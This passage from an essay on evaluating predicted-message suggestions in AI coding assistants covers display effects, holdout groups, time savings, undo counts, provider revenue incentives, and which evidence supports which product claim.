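The display effect counts only changes towards or away from the predicted message. A suggestion can also lead users to send a message that is neither the predicted one nor the one they would otherwise have sent, as when someone reads "commit this" and replies "don't commit yet". Researchers should therefore compare how often the two groups make each kind of request, such as asking for tests, commits or explanations.

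Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a broader measure called performative power, which is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a company could cause by switching from its current practice to another. For a message box, the alternatives would include different suggestions as well as an empty box. A small display effect may therefore mean only that the company currently suggests what users already want, and it doesn't show that the company has little power over them.

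Randomising whole sessions is the best way to count extra messages, because the total number of messages per session then shows whether suggestions add requests or only change their order. The total can fall if an early test run catches a mistake that would otherwise have taken several messages to fix.

Estimates of time saved should subtract the time people spend reading suggestions they don't use. Suppose a suggestion saves three seconds in the 25 percent of turns in which users accept it, but takes half a second to read in the other 75 percent. The average saving is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375 seconds per turn. A wrong request that starts ten minutes of unwanted work would cancel out the savings from about 1,600 turns, so researchers also need to measure the time until the task is finished.

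GitHub Copilot's developers count the code suggestions that users accept, dismiss and ignore, along with the accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds and after five minutes. They warn that a good result on one measure can hide a problem on another, since showing more suggestions may increase both acceptances and interruptions. In one experiment, they stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, which reduced dismissals per user by 22 percent without changing the model. For a suggested message, a better check would be whether the resulting work is still in the project the next day.

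Users who regret a message often try to undo its effects by interrupting the assistant, reversing its changes or asking it to go back. Researchers should count these events in both groups, because people also regret messages they wrote themselves. *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (2026) counts the corrections that undo wrong predictions. Most files needed fewer than ten. Files with high acceptance rates didn't consistently need more or fewer, so the acceptance rate would have been a poor guide to how many mistakes users had to fix.

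Users' ratings can't replace measures of task success. In Louie and colleagues' trial, 25 psychotherapy students practised with simulated patients, and after each session the program randomly chose one of four review exercises. Students rated an exercise that combined AI feedback with detailed reflection 1.29 points higher on a seven-point scale than the simplest exercise, but they scored lower on the use of strong questions in the session that followed it. The researchers suggest that the students may have been trying out approaches that the trial didn't measure.

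In the same trial, among students who completed the detailed exercise, 2 of the 17 who saw an AI alternative kept their original response, compared with 5 of the 10 who saw none. Of the 15 who changed their response after seeing the alternative, 10 combined the AI's text with their own and 5 adopted it word for word, so counting only exact matches could miss most of the change. The numbers are small and most students skipped the exercise, so this is only weak evidence about how often a suggestion changes what people write.

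Finally, researchers can tell users about the influence and ask whether they approve. They can explain that people who saw "run the tests" ran them more often and looked at the changes less often, then ask which the user would rather have done, now that the result is known. They can't tell a user that a suggestion changed a particular message, because the experiment measures only average effects.

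Researchers should also ask people in the hidden group whether they would have liked to see the suggestion. People tend to defend what they have already done, and some writers in the essay experiments treated accepted sentences as their own. If only users who had accepted a suggestion answered, this tendency would look like approval. The approval is more convincing if people in the hidden group also say they would have wanted the reminder.

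### Whose interest counts

Extra messages can earn the provider money. A customer who pays by usage pays for each one, while a subscriber may reach a limit sooner and move to a more expensive plan. But if the subscriber never reaches the limit, extra messages only add to the provider's costs.

Companies present these features as help for the user, so whether an extra message counts as a benefit should depend on the user's interests, and also on the employer's if the employer pays. The provider's revenue shouldn't count as a benefit, because it is a cost to the people the feature is supposed to help.

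Suppose suggestions lead to 40 extra messages per 1,000 turns, and each costs the customer 20 cents. In 25 cases, the assistant finds a problem that the user is glad to know about. In the other 15, it does work that the user throws away. The provider receives $8, as it would if all 40 were useless. A rise in messages is therefore no evidence that the feature helps, and a company that profits from the rise should publish how it will measure success before it sees the results.

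Predictions count toward Claude Code users' limits or bills, so users in a holdout would bear a small charge for predictions they never see. The company should cover that charge.

### Is acceptance enough?

Many companies treat acceptance as the goal. Cognition promises "25-75% more accepted code" in the title of *Windsurf Tab v2*, its announcement about code suggestions in the Windsurf editor. When click rates on Baidu's suggested queries kept improving during a seven-day test, Min and colleagues took this as a sign that higher click rates also improve the user's experience.

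There is a good case for this view. A suggestion is a convenience, and people who don't like it can ignore it or turn it off. A restaurant doesn't judge its menu by whether diners would have ordered the same dishes without one. Hidden accuracy measures suggestions that users never see, so it seems to describe a product that nobody uses. It also penalises good suggestions. A reminder to run forgotten tests counts as a wrong prediction when hidden, although the user may be grateful for it when it appears.

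However, acceptance doesn't show whether a suggestion was a good reminder or a diversion. A programmer who accepts "run the tests" and catches a mistake is counted the same as one who accepts "commit this" and never reads through a risky change they had meant to check. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of about 30 percent for code suggestions in JetBrains editors. It cites research finding that some programmers know what they want and use suggestions to get there faster, while others use them to explore. The research also found that novices sometimes follow suggestions that don't fit their intentions and end up in a cycle of debugging. The same acceptance rate could come from any mixture of these behaviors.

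Making acceptance the target may also produce worse suggestions. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites researchers who proposed the acceptance rate as a stand-in for how productive programmers feel. Another group found that optimising the acceptance rate leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions. A rejected suggestion can still help, for example by reminding a programmer of a function's name even though the rest of the code is wrong.

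Counting only accepted suggestions also misses some correct predictions. *All You Need Is Logs* (2022) reports a test of two code completion models. In 42 percent of sessions with the old model and 35 percent with the new one, users typed out a word that was already in the list of suggestions.

Hidden accuracy measures how often users would have made the predicted request anyway, so it is useful even if nobody uses a product that hides its predictions. Without it, nobody can tell whether a suggestion saved users some typing or changed what they asked for.

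A stronger argument is that a suggestion may be better than the user's own idea, and the experiment can test this. If people who see suggestions finish more tasks, undo less work and approve of the influence when they learn about it, the suggestions are good advice even if they are poor predictions of what users want. In that case, low accuracy when the suggestions are hidden is not a fault.

These aims can require opposite choices. Spotify's rule withholds a recommendation from people who would find the music anyway. Applied to a message box, the same rule would hide "run the tests" from a programmer who was about to type it. But a tool for saving typing should show the suggestion then, because it saves effort and changes nothing else. If users' messages match the intent of hidden suggestions almost as often as that of displayed ones, and users rarely send extra messages, the acceptance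 rate is a reasonable measure of how useful such a tool is.

The right standard therefore depends on what the company claims. Qwen's user guide describes its feature as predicting what the user would naturally type next, which is a claim about how accurate the predictions are when the user can't see them.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| People use the suggestions | Acceptance rate, and how often suggestions appear |
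| The program can tell what users are about to ask for | Hidden accuracy by intent match, compared with stock requests |
| The program can tell when it is likely to be right | Calibration and a proper score on hidden turns |
| The suggestions hardly change what people ask for | A display effect close to zero with a narrow confidence interval, and a similar mix of requests in both groups |
| The suggestions save time | Time to finish tasks in randomised sessions |
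| The suggestions improve people's decisions | Task success, undoing and informed approval in randomised groups |

In the example where accuracy is 30 percent with the prediction hidden and 35 percent with it displayed, a company could truthfully say that users sent the suggested message 35 percent of the time, but not that it had foreseen 35 percent of their messages.
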